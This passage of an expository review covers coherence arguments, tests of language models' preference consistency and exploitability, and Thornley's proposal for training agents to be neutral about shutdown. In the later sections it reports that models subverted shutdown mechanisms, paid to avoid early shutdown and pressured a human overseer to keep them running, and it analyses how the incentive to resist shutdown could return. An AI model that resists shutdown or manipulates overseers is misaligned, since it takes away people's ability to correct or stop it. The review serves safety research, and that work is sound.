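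The limit is looser in long loops, so a small inconsistency at each choice does not guarantee that all the values are close together. For example, a system in a ring of a hundred states might be able to stay or move to the next state, and always move when it has one move left. Its choice can be within 0.01 of optimal from every state even if the best state is worth 0.99 more than the worst, because each step down the ring loses only 0.01.

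To apply the theorem, an observer also has to know what the system would do from every state. A single run can never fail the test if more than one final state was possible, because we can assign utility 1 to the final state the system reached and 0 to all the others. If the system starts in A and stays there, A may be its favourite. Only further runs, starting from B and from C, show that it stays wherever it is. An engineer may be able to arrange those runs for a program, but we mostly have to guess what a person or a country would do from other starting points.

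A more serious problem is that the proof fails when the system does not know which state it is in, because its choices then depend on its beliefs and we can no longer assign one value to each state. A sensible agent may leave a good position for a bad one and come back, because it learned something on the way. Wentworth and Lorell do expect that moves with random results would be easy to add. But the theorem neither assumes nor derives probabilities, whereas the usual argument for expected utility is supposed to supply both probabilities and utilities.

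Almost any behaviour can also be reasonable given the right beliefs. If the system that stays put is convinced that moving would destroy it, its behaviour fits any final values that make destruction the worst result. More generally, Ngo points out that for any limited record of an agent's actions, some strange set of starting beliefs makes all of them reasonable. An observer has to rule out such beliefs as unreasonable, and there is no agreed definition of an unreasonable belief either. More realistic theorems still needed to be developed in October 2025, when a reader of *Coherence of Caches and Agents* proposed that violations of the Bellman equations might show up physically, as backtracking, repeated work and waste heat.

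Wentworth and Lorell say their theorem is about revealed preference, and that a system usually still has revealed preferences when people describe it with some other notion of preference. This is fair if the question is what the system will bring about. But inferring a preference from each choice, as the theorem requires, means counting a system that keeps Lisbon when it could have had Oslo as ranking Lisbon at least as high. The woman with the job offers would deny that she had ranked them. Her choices may promote no particular final state, and she may still miss out on nothing she prefers to what she has.

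To avoid ever choosing something worse than an option she has turned down, she also has to remember those options, and the theorem allows no memory beyond the current state. To represent her, we have to split Lisbon into several states that record her earlier refusals. Ngo thinks that any discussion of coherence has to include an agent's memories in the state, since gathering information would otherwise look like going in a circle. But if each state records the entire path to it, the system can reach that state in only one way, and preferences over final states become preferences over histories.

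This happens with language models, as another reader of *Coherence of Caches and Agents* pointed out. People usually model one as an agent by treating the text so far as the state and the choice of the next token, a word or piece of a word, as the action. Texts only grow, so the model never returns to an earlier state, and exactly one path leads to each text. If the model always picks its most probable token, we can assign utility 1 to the text it would write from the start and 0 to every other text of that length. This makes its policy optimal, so every language model run this way counts as coherent.

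Under the theorem's test, a language model that chooses its tokens at random is never coherent, although the same network is always coherent when its tokens are chosen without randomness. If every token has some chance of appearing at every step, the model could produce any text of a given length. Its average result then equals the best possible one only if all those texts have the same value. To learn anything about a language model's preferences, an experimenter has to describe its options in some other way, for instance by what the text says or what happens when somebody acts on it.

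## Language models tested for exploitability and consistent preferences

Experimenters study a language model's preferences by asking it to choose between outcomes, such as owning a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They search its answers for cycles, fit a utility function to them, or check them against the standard axioms. Some also ask the model for probabilities and calculate how much a bookmaker could win by exploiting them.

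### Fitting a utility function to pairwise choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving $10 to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and required the answer "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers to calculate the percentage of the time a model chose each outcome.

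They then fitted a utility model that gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². It assumes that the language model draws a fresh utility for both outcomes at each comparison and picks the higher. The chance that it picks x over y is then

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick the better outcome 84% of the time. The researchers looked for the averages and variances that best matched the answers, and checked how well these predicted other comparisons.

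The predictions were more accurate for larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if each choice were a coin toss. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the probability-weighted average of their outcomes' values. The models tested, including GPT-4o, are now old, so the trend with size matters more than the exact figures.

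Another of their experiments resembles the backward calculation that values a position by what it leads to. They described 20 small processes, each with two starting states, two endings and the probabilities that connect them. If the good ending is worth 1 and the bad one 0, a start with a 70% chance of the good ending should be worth 0.7. Larger models' utilities came closer to this pattern. The fit was much worse when the probabilities were unrealistic, for example when hard work made a promotion less likely.

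These results are good evidence that large models' answers are far from random, but weaker evidence that the models can't be money-pumped. Five hundred outcomes make more than 20 million triples, so a cycle rate of 1% would leave about 200,000 cycles, and a dealer needs only one. However, many of these cycles may come from near-ties that the model would answer differently the next time, so a dealer could not rely on them.

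Mazeika and colleagues also treat decisiveness, meaning how far the percentages are from 50, as a sign of completeness. But completeness allows indifference, so an agent that is indifferent between all 500 outcomes has complete preferences, even though it would get the lowest possible decisiveness score.

### Rankings that appear only on average

Pooling a model's answers can produce a ranking that the model never followed. Suppose a model compares three wrongs, X, Y and Z, and its answers depend on which one comes first in the question.

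| The model calls | Original order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X worse than Y | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Y worse than Z | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| X worse than Z | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In the original order, the model usually calls X worse than Y, Y worse than Z, and Z worse than X, which is a cycle. In the reversed order, its usual answers form a cycle in the other direction. The averages still rank X worst, then Y, then Z.

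Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found this effect in real models. They gave five models pairs of short stories, each about a violation of one of seven moral principles such as loyalty or sanctity, and asked which violation was worse. With six levels of severity and two presentation orders, each model produced 12 sets of choices. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model's first token rather than estimating it from repeated samples.

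In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable answers fitted a single ranking of the seven principles. Seven principles make 21 pairs, and if a coin toss decided each pair, only about one set in 400 would fit a ranking. But the models were rarely decisive. Only eight sets passed when the researchers required a probability of at least 90% in every pair, and six of those came from GPT-5.2. Thirteen sets passed another test, which checked whether the model could be drawing at random from several rankings.

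Reversing the order of the stories changed the ranking or which choices violated transitivity in 26 of 30 cases. It almost inverted one of Grok's rankings. Yet when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, and these rankings were nearly the same. Gemini's averages fitted a mixture of rankings, although none of its 12 individual sets did.

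This weakens the evidence for stable utilities in *Utility Engineering*, which also pools answers across both orders of the options. If a model always answers "A" to some pair, its pooled score is 50%, as if it were indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's fitted utilities barely changed when they translated the questions, reworded them or relabelled the options. But an average can be stable even when the individual answers depend on the order.

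The two studies disagree less about cycles than it may seem. Seven principles make 35 triples, so a cycle rate of 1% per triple could put a cycle in up to 35% of the sets. Wasson and colleagues found at least one cycle in 40% of the sets. They also switched off the models' reasoning, the text a model generates before answering, which probably affected the results.

### Checking the axioms one at a time

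Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested models on the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. They scored models by the proportion of decisions that satisfied the axioms. Models that reasoned before answering scored consistently higher than those that did not, across several families and sizes. The researchers conclude that models without reasoning often fail even the basic requirements, and that it makes little sense to estimate utility functions for them.

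With reasoning on, the small model Qwen3-4B valued money nearly in proportion to its amount and switched from a sure payment to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value became higher. But it strongly preferred a gamble with known odds of 50% to one with unknown odds. Elga and Gustafsson's pump can exploit an agent with this preference if the agent looks ahead and its other preferences are consistent, so the model could still be exploitable even if it scored highly on the four axioms.

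Sometimes it is unclear which preference to record. Tak and colleagues asked a slightly larger Qwen model to choose between $20 and $30, and allowed the answer "Indifferent". The model's reasoning settled on "Indifferent", on the grounds that it cannot receive money, but its final answer was $30. An economist who works with revealed preference would count only the final answer.

The researchers also told models to pretend to feel emotions. This lowered the axiom scores only a little but changed the preferences a great deal, and models told to be afraid almost never gambled. This is path dependence with a hidden state that an outsider can set, so a dealer who can write part of the prompt could profit from it. Suppose the model gives up a guaranteed $5 for a 10% chance of $100. The dealer then tells it to be afraid and offers a guaranteed $4 for the gamble. The model accepts and ends up with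 a dollar less than it started with.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments, such as one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with a return of 12% and a deviation of 20%. The models had to answer with a single token. Their choices were almost perfectly transitive, and they rejected investments that were worse in both return and risk.

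The models did worse when the presentation changed. Moving an investment within the menu could change how strongly a model favoured it, and so could adding a third investment clearly worse than one of the others. Buchanan and Foster found that such changes usually leave the ranking intact and reverse a choice only when the model is close to indifferent.

All twelve models avoided risk, but how strongly varied by developer. Qwen3-4B hardly avoided risk when it reasoned first. The models and tasks differ too much for a firm comparison, but a model may well have different utility functions when it answers immediately and when it reasons first.

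### Budgets and the money a dealer could take

Economists have a test that examines what people buy as prices change, rather than asking which of two things they prefer. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) gives an example with two goods, which could be peppers and mushrooms.

A shopper buys 1 pepper and 2 mushrooms when a pepper costs $1 and a mushroom $2. When the prices later swap, she buys 2 peppers and 1 mushroom. She spends $5 each time, although the other basket would have cost only $4. Each time, a dealer could sell her the basket she chose for $5 and buy the other for $4. After both rounds, the dealer would have the same stock and $2 more.

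The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids such purchases. One basket is revealed preferred to another if the shopper bought it when she could have afforded the other, or if a chain of such choices links the first to the second. GARP requires that she never buy a basket when one revealed preferred to it costs less. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that purchases satisfy GARP exactly when they maximise some continuous, increasing and concave utility function.

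Afriat's cost-efficiency index measures how far a shopper is from satisfying GARP. It is calculated by shrinking her budgets when comparing baskets until the contradiction disappears. Here that happens when each $5 counts as $4, so her index is 0.8. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1. Money-pump indices measure how much a dealer could take from her, here $2 of the $10 she spends.

Andrews (2026) explains in *Revealed Rationality* that both kinds of index have drawbacks. The cost-efficiency index can be 1 even though GARP fails, if a basket costs exactly as much as the budget allows. He proves that this has probability zero when the experimenter draws prices at random from a continuous range and the shopper always spends her whole budget. Money-pump indices are positive exactly when GARP fails, but they can jump when a purchase changes slightly.

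A dealer can sometimes profit from a shopper who has a utility function. In another of Lanier and colleagues' examples, someone buys one unit of each of two festive goods when they cost $1 each, and two of each when they cost $2 each. A dealer who trades against her loses $2 in the first round and makes $4 in the second, for a net profit of $2. But her purchases satisfy GARP, and she may just want more in the festive season. A violation of GARP requires a pump in which the dealer makes money in every round.

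The best-known results for language models are now dated. Andrews describes a 2023 study in which Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to spend in decisions about risk, time, other people and food. The model's average index was above 0.997 in each of the four. People do worse in comparable experiments. However, the tests had only two goods and fairly few budgets, so there were few ways for choices to be inconsistent. Andrews also cites a 2025 study by Wen, in which assigning a role such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" made a model's purchases much less consistent. He recommends testing a model within one role at a time, since it is not clear that one network playing two roles should have the same preferences in both.

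Andrews cites a 2025 conference paper by Alina Chadwick, Anson Kahng and Jens Kipper, *Dutch books and money pumps*, as an example of a money pump against models. According to Andrews, they observed that a trader can exploit models directly, using a sequence of trades when the models' rankings are intransitive and a set of bets when their probabilities are incoherent.

### Betting against a model's probabilities

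In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) compute the most profitable Dutch book that a bookmaker could make against a model's forecasts. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model states for event i, and let bᵢ be the bookmaker's stake on that event, which is negative if she bets against it. She pays bᵢpᵢ up front and receives bᵢ if the event happens. A linear program finds the stakes that maximize her profit in the worst outcome, with the total size of the stakes limited to 1.

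Against the person who was 60% confident of rain and 60% confident of no rain, this profit is 10 cents per euro staked. The nearest coherent forecast is 50% for each event, which lowers both probabilities by 10 percentage points. Andrews and Sarkar show that the profit always equals the largest correction to any single probability in the nearest coherent forecast.

Researchers gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. Four basic ranges can form 14 events, and the researchers asked about each event in a separate session. One model gave 40% to a return between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 38.33% to one between 0 and 1, and 81.67% to one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is only 78.33%. An outsider who buys a third of a unit of a bet on each of the two narrower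 ranges and sells a third of a unit of a bet on the wider range is certain to make 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

The average guaranteed profit over 100 cases ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding could explain at most 0.005 cents. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, was more coherent than newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Coherence therefore does not always rise with general ability, although the researchers used each provider's default reasoning setting, which may have let some models reason more than others. Models with more coherent forecasts were usually more accurate, but the models differed far less in accuracy than in coherence.

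Andrews and Sarkar then varied the question for GPT-OSS-120B:

- When they asked about two stocks and included events that involve both, the guaranteed profit rose.
- A step-by-step forecasting procedure increased it, while a table of past frequencies reduced it.
- Irrelevant remarks could increase it about tenfold. The worst were a gut feeling that the probability was around 70% and a statement of optimism about the stock, but even a note that the user's phone battery was at 70% had an effect.
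- Averaging five answers helped little, because 95% of the answers were the same all five times.
- When the model saw all 14 events in one question, the profit fell almost to zero.

The last result matters most for exploitation. A dealer would find almost nothing to exploit in a single conversation but could profit by spreading the same bets over 14. A company takes this risk when it lets copies of a model quote prices to separate customers. No copy has a record of what the others quoted, so an agent that depends on memory to avoid losses has no protection.

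These profits measure inconsistency, and nobody won money from the models. A model that states a probability has not agreed to bet at that price. Coherent forecasts can also be unreasonable. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

### Forced choices hide preference gaps

A model that must answer "A" or "B" will appear to prefer one option or, if its answers split evenly, to be indifferent. It cannot report a preference gap, where it neither prefers one option nor is indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues' method therefore assumes completeness, the axiom that is hardest to defend with coherence arguments. Buchanan and Foster count a model's preferences as complete if it picks something from the menu, but a model choosing at random would also meet that test. Tak and colleagues add the answer "Indifferent",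 which still gives the model no way to report a gap.

The same mistake can make a sensible chooser look irrational. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers the people who compare pairs of model answers to produce training data. If one of them has to choose between two answers that she cannot compare, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A system that learns from her choices will treat the switch as irrational.

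Budget tests can also indicate a preference cycle when there is only a preference gap. Suppose the shopper with peppers and mushrooms has a preference gap between her two baskets and will buy either one if she can afford it. She may then make the purchases that violate GARP even though she prefers neither basket to the other. If she does not mind which basket she buys first, she has still missed a sure gain, because she could have bought the same two baskets for $8 instead of $10.

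Small bonuses can reveal a gap, as they would for the woman with the job offers. Her comparisons would come out like this if her choice is random whenever she has no preference:

| Comparison | If she is indifferent between the cities | If she has a gap between them |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo or Lisbon | Each half the time | Each half the time |
| Oslo with bonus or plain Oslo | Bonus | Bonus |
| Lisbon with bonus or plain Lisbon | Bonus | Bonus |
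| Oslo with bonus or plain Lisbon | Oslo | Each half the time |
| Lisbon with bonus or plain Oslo | Lisbon | Each half the time |

Language models are noisy, so the experimenter needs all five comparisons. Suppose a language model picks Oslo with the bonus over plain Oslo 99% of the time, but picks Lisbon about half the time against either. This pattern could indicate a gap, but the utility model that Mazeika and colleagues fit can almost reproduce it by giving Lisbon the same average utility as plain Oslo and 900 times the variance. The utility model then predicts 99% for the first comparison and 54% for Oslo with the bonus against Lisbon. Adding a bonus to Lisbon distinguishes the two explanations. A language model with a gap would nearly always pick Lisbon with the bonus over plain Lisbon, whereas the utility model predicts that it would do so only 53% of the time.

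None of the designs described here makes all five comparisons. The sample outcomes in *Utility Engineering*, such as a kayak, a horse and a flat in New York, don't include slightly improved versions of each other. Its experiments on exchange rates come closer, because they vary the number of lives or years of life on each side. Mazeika and colleagues use them to estimate that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They assume that the utility of N lives follows a curve of the form a ln N + b, and the curves fit well. But one would compute a single exchange rate this way whether or not there is a gap. A gap would show up as a range in which adding lives on one side left the probability of choosing either country near 50%.

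Buchanan and Foster found that models respond smoothly to gradual changes in return and risk. This is some evidence against wide gaps in their preferences between investments, though a smooth response can also be nearly flat. Such gaps may be easier to find in moral choices. In Wasson and colleagues' study, the models' choices often depended on the order of the stories, as an agent's might when its preferences do not settle the matter. Indifference or a bias towards one answer would have the same effect, and making one of the wrongs slightly worse would help to distinguish these explanations.

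### From answers to actions

A model can have incoherent probabilities without circular preferences, or the reverse. Researchers have measured both failures in many models but know much less about missed sure gains. The models Buchanan and Foster tested rejected clearly worse investments when the better one was on the same menu, but the coherence arguments depend on gains that take two steps. An experimenter could test whether a model looks ahead or gets stuck by offering it the recruiter's two swaps, by way of Lisbon, once with the offers announced in advance and once without.

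Models lose some consistency even when they go from answering "A" or "B" to choosing freely. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a Boston museum, and checked whether the model named the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so a little over 60% of the time. That is far better than chance if there are many paintings, but a third or more of the choices did not maximise the fitted utility function.

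*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) directly tested whether models revise their beliefs consistently over many steps. Models played Twenty Questions and classified invented proteins through a series of experiments. After each result, the researchers compared the model's probabilities with those given by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs. Without reasoning, models generally broke the rule. Modern reasoning models computed the right probabilities exactly in the simpler protein problems and stayed consistent over ten or more results. When they could run code, they came close even where no exact formula exists.

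Failures of this kind are exploitable in principle. Suppose a system gives an event a probability of 60% now, but expects its forecasts after the next piece of news to average 50%. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, prove that if the current probability and the expected average differ by D, a bookmaker who trades before and after the news can take up to D/(1 + D) of the system's initial wealth for certain. Here that is about 9%. They studied statistical models that choose which data to collect next, and found that such inconsistency often changed the choice. The harm from the change depended mainly on how accurate the model was. An agent with incoherent beliefs may therefore do well for a long time if no one trades against it to exploit them.

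No comparable evidence here covers an agent's preferences during a long task. Mazeika and colleagues placed their questions inside long records of software work and found that GPT-4o-mini's utilities hardly changed. But the model only read those records, while an agent at work also fills its context with its own plans, other people's requests and the results of its actions. Remarks about a phone battery changed GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts, so this material could well change an agent's choices. It could also help the agent avoid exploitation, since an agent that can still see its earlier trades can notice that it is about to buy back what it has just sold. An experimenter could test this by giving an agent goods and a budget for a long job, having a dealer make offers along the way, and comparing what the agent has left with what it could have kept by refusing every offer.

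## Agents trained to have no preference about when they are shut down

Researchers have hardly looked for preference gaps in language models, but one proposal in AI safety would deliberately add a gap to AI systems. It addresses the shutdown problem, which is how to build agents that work competently and still let people switch them off. An agent with almost any goal has some reason to keep running, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off. Benavoli and colleagues describe tests by Schlatter and colleagues in which leading models of 2025, such as Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

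Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is everything an agent does and encounters until shutdown. Such an agent can prefer making six paperclips to making five if both trajectories end at noon, but it has no preference between any trajectory that ends at noon and any that ends at midnight. Thornley uses paperclips because he wants the agent to allow shutdown even if training has given it a useless goal.

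### Why a tie is not enough

Suppose instead that the agent is exactly indifferent between making 5 paperclips before a noon shutdown and making 8 before a midnight shutdown. If it finds a way to make a ninth paperclip in the afternoon, it will prefer the midnight shutdown and give up something to avoid shutdown at noon. If it finds a way to make a sixth in the morning, it will prefer the noon shutdown and may press its own off switch. Thornley calls this a knife edge, because indifference keeps the agent from trying to influence when it is shut down only while the two options are exactly equal in value.

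Two theorems, one by Soares and colleagues and one by Thornley, show that under fairly mild conditions an agent will rarely lack a preference about when it shuts down. Both assume that the agent's preferences are complete, so Thornley drops that assumption. If the agent has a preference gap between shutdown at noon and shutdown at midnight, adding a paperclip to either option doesn't make the agent prefer it. The gap has to be wider than the one between the woman's job offers. A large enough bonus would presumably settle her choice, but the agent must not come to prefer midnight however many paperclips it could make in the afternoon.

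Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X, and lacks a preference if it sometimes picks each. Wentworth's committees, by contrast, keep what they have when they lack a preference. Thornley's definition seems to imply that the agent will choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley replies that a competent agent always chooses between gambles over the same set of shutdown times, never between one certain time and another. Whatever it does, it gives every shutdown time some probability, because if it ruled one out completely, no evidence could ever change its mind.

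### Ignoring the odds of shutdown

In Thornley's main example, an agent can allow shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting it.

| | Paperclips if it runs for one step | Paperclips if it runs for two steps | Chance of two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length of time it might run before being shut down. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip at both lengths, so it allows shutdown. Thornley calls this property neutrality, meaning that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability from one length to another.

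To derive neutrality from the preference gap, he assumes that an agent won't pay to shift the odds among options if it has no preference between any of them. In his example, an ice-cream shop picks your free flavour by spinning a wheel. If you have no preference between any of the flavours on it, you won't pay the owner a dollar to make pistachio more likely.

This way of reasoning has a well-known failure. The philosopher James Joyce describes a shady character who asks for $10 to protect your parked car. Whether you come back to an intact windscreen or a smashed one, you would rather not have paid. But you should pay, because paying makes a smashed windscreen much less likely. Thornley answers that you would rather lose $10 and have an intact windscreen than keep the $10 and have a smashed one, whereas his agent has no preference between a long run with 2 paperclips and a short run with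 1. This is a good reply, and it depends entirely on that gap in the agent's preferences.

Neutrality does not settle every choice. An investment may pay nothing if the agent is shut down early and a lot if it keeps running, so neither investing nor declining is better for every length of time before shutdown. Thornley therefore adds conditions, including transitivity and a weak form of independence. He proves that the agent then judges an option by adding up its expected utility for each possible length, ignoring how likely the option makes each length. The agent behaves like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it cannot affect when it is shut down, although its actual beliefs may be accurate.

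The agent therefore has complete preferences once deployed. Its preferences are incomplete only between options that guarantee different shutdown times, and it faces those choices only in training. It has a utility function over the gambles it faces in deployment, but its preferences violate the independence axiom.

Ignoring the odds of being shut down also makes the agent reckless. Suppose it cares only about its user's bank balance. It can earn $1 legally and have a 99% chance of running long enough to earn another $100, or steal $2 and have only a 1% chance of running that long. Stealing yields a dollar more whether the agent runs for a short or a long time, so it steals, even though its expected total is then $3 instead of $100. Thornley accepts this drawback. The user can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about the law, which is not possible with an agent that resists shutdown.

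### A reward for varying the length

Standard training would not produce the gap. When an agent can see exactly what state it is in, at least one of the best policies involves no randomness, so training tends to make the agent choose the same trajectory length every time. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) introduced a reward that avoids this, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST).

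The agent goes through the same environment many times without seeing or remembering which lengths it chose before. On run i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, n is how often the agent has already chosen the current length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect in a run of that length. Dividing by m stops longer runs from earning more just because they contain more coins.

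With two lengths, two runs and λ = 0.9, the multiplier in front of c/m is 1 on the first run. On the second, it is 0.95 if the agent repeats its earlier length and 1.05 if it switches. The agent can't remember which length it chose earlier, so the best it can do is choose each length with probability 1/2 on every run and then collect as much as possible within that length.

The 2024 experiments used gridworlds, small maps where an agent moves between squares, picks up coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. The agents stored their policies in tables, without neural networks, and learned both to vary the length and to collect coins well. Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, moved on to neural networks and tested them on maps they had not seen. They used two measures:

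- **Neutrality** is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, in bits. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent picks each half the time and 0 if it always picks the same one.
- **Usefulness** is the share of the available coins the agent collects, given the length it chose.

| Training | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.64 |
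| A2C, DReST | 0.77 | 0.74 |

PPO and A2C are standard learning algorithms. An agent that picked one of two lengths 79% of the time would have a neutrality of about 0.75, so that score is still some way from choosing evenly. The higher usefulness surprised the researchers. Agents with the ordinary reward did better on the maps they had trained on, so the researchers suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from memorising those maps.

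The usefulness score doesn't count the reward an agent loses by choosing at random between short and long runs. In one map, the best short run collects a coin worth 2 and the best long run collects a coin worth 4. A perfect DReST agent picks each length half the time, so it averages 3 when it could always have had 4. Thornley's argument implies that the agent won't choose at random like this when doing real work, but Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested how useful neutral agents are in the ordinary sense.

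### Language models that can pay to keep running

Cullen and colleagues also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 written scenarios. In one scenario, the model has to write a policy memo. It can keep the default shutdown time or ask for a later one, and in either case it can choose between a better and a worse result. Before training, Qwen chose the later shutdown 99.5% of the time and Llama 79%. After training, both models chose it about half the time on new tasks and almost never picked the worse result.

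A harder test used gambles, which the training had not included. For example, a model drafting a speech for a mayor might have a 60% chance of an early shutdown, when the draft would score 4, and a 40% chance of a late one, when it would score 9. The model could spend time reducing the chance of early shutdown to 30%, but the draft would then score one point less in either case. This would raise the expected score from 6 to 6.5, so an agent that maximises expected score would do it, while a neutral agent would not.

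| | Average probability of paying | Scenarios where paying is the likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 62% | 59% |
| Qwen after DReST | 30% | 1% |
| Llama before training | 42% | 53% |
| Llama after DReST | 23% | 0% |

The training taught the models only to vary the length when outcomes were certain, so this result supports Thornley's argument that neutrality follows from the gap. But a neutral agent would never pay, and Qwen still pays three times in ten when its answers are sampled according to its probabilities. It almost never pays only if it always gives its most likely answer.

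Llama may also have learned a general aversion to changing the shutdown time rather than neutrality. In a control test, changing the shutdown odds improved the score for either length, so a neutral agent should have changed them, but the trained Llama was reluctant to. Qwen favoured the change in this test, and was close to indifferent when the change did not lower the score.

In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model could influence a human overseer to keep it running. DReST training cut the rate at which it did so from 91% to 47%.

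All of these models chose from a list of answers, and none was working on a long task when someone tried to stop it. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a test that Thornley helped develop, comes closer to that situation. It inserts a shutdown request into the record of an agent's work and lets the agent check whether the request is genuine before it stops or carries on.

### How the incentive to resist can come back

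Neutrality keeps an agent from resisting shutdown only if resisting would leave the agent worse off for every possible length of run. Thornley thinks this is almost always so, because resisting takes time or energy that the agent could use for its goal. The condition can fail when the length of a run is evidence about something else.

Suppose the agent from the table would conclude that it is powerful if it resisted shutdown and survived, and would then expect 10 paperclips in total from a two-step run. Resisting now gives it 0 paperclips if the run lasts one step and 10 if it lasts two, while allowing shutdown gives it 1 or 3. Neither option is better for both lengths, so neutrality no longer determines its choice. If the agent weights the two lengths equally, it resists.

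Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would make a feeble attempt, which would probably fail. He also expects agents to be less sure about human intentions than about their own power. Surviving without resisting would then be better news, because it would suggest that people are willing to let the agent continue. These replies are plausible for agents that people can easily overpower. But if a system can block shutdown with almost no effort, a feeble attempt may succeed.

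Another problem, called managing the news, arises before the agent learns something. An agent has two working steps left, worth $1 each, and may get a third. A coin toss decides what the third step is worth:

- After heads, the agent will certainly get the third step but earn nothing in it.
- After tails, it has only a 20% chance of getting the third step, which would bring in $3.

The agent can now build a robot that will resist shutdown after tails, raising the chance of a third step to 80%. (Thornley's text has the robot act after heads, but his numbers fit tails.) If the agent stops after two steps, it has $2 with or without the robot. If it gets a third step, its expected total is $2.50 without the robot and $3.33 with it, because the robot makes a larger share of the three-step runs profitable. So a neutral agent builds the robot if doing so is free.

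Once the coin has landed on tails, the agent would not pay to resist, because resisting would leave it with less money for either length. Thornley concludes that managing the news is a danger only if the agent can bind itself in advance, and he expects doing so to be costly.

This fits badly with his defence of preference gaps against money pumps, which is that an agent can make a plan and stick to it. Suppose resisting after tails costs 10 cents. Before the toss, the plan to resist gives the agent $1.90 if it stops after two steps and an average of $3.29 if it gets a third. Without the plan, it gets $2 if it stops after two steps and an average of $2.50 if it gets a third. If the agent weights the two lengths equally, it adopts the plan, and if it is resolute, it then resists shutdown.

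An agent that uses its memory only when its present preferences don't settle a choice would not resist, because it never acts against a present preference. This protects it from pumps that exploit the gap in its preferences, but pumps that exploit violations of independence can still work on it, as they do on a sophisticated investor. Thornley acknowledges that such pumps might push neutral agents to change their preferences. He expects the change to be difficult and resource-intensive. He also expects people to notice it easily, because a neutral agent would use as few resources as possible to make the change and would not spend more to hide it.

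### Whether the gap lasts

Even if training produces a gap in an agent's preferences, a long series of choices might shrink the set of options the agent is willing to take until it behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* reaches different conclusions for choices the agent foresees and choices it does not.

For foreseen choices, he gives the same answer as he did for the mule. The plans the agent did not pick were just as acceptable at the start, so the set of acceptable plans has not shrunk.

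Unforeseen offers can narrow the agent's choices. If the woman with the job offers has swapped Oslo with the bonus for Lisbon and the recruiter then unexpectedly offers Oslo without the bonus, her memory policy requires her to keep Lisbon, although she has no preference between the two. Petersen proves that this cannot happen if the new offers contain only outcomes she had already considered.

When new outcomes appear, Petersen limits their effect by sorting outcomes into classes. The agent can compare two outcomes if and only if they are in the same class. The memory policy excludes an outcome only if the agent has turned down a better one, so it never excludes the best outcome in a class. However many choices the agent faces, it can still choose among the best outcomes of the different classes. In Thornley's proposal, each trajectory length is a class, so the preferential gap between the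 best trajectories of different lengths remains. The proof assumes that preference and comparability are both transitive and that there are no chance events, which Petersen left for later work.

Wentworth objected that for foreseen choices this only "frontloads all the trammelling", since the agent acts as if its preferences were complete once it has picked a plan. That would be useless for shutdown, because the agent might pick a plan in which somebody presses the shutdown button, or one in which nobody does, and then defend that plan against its operators.

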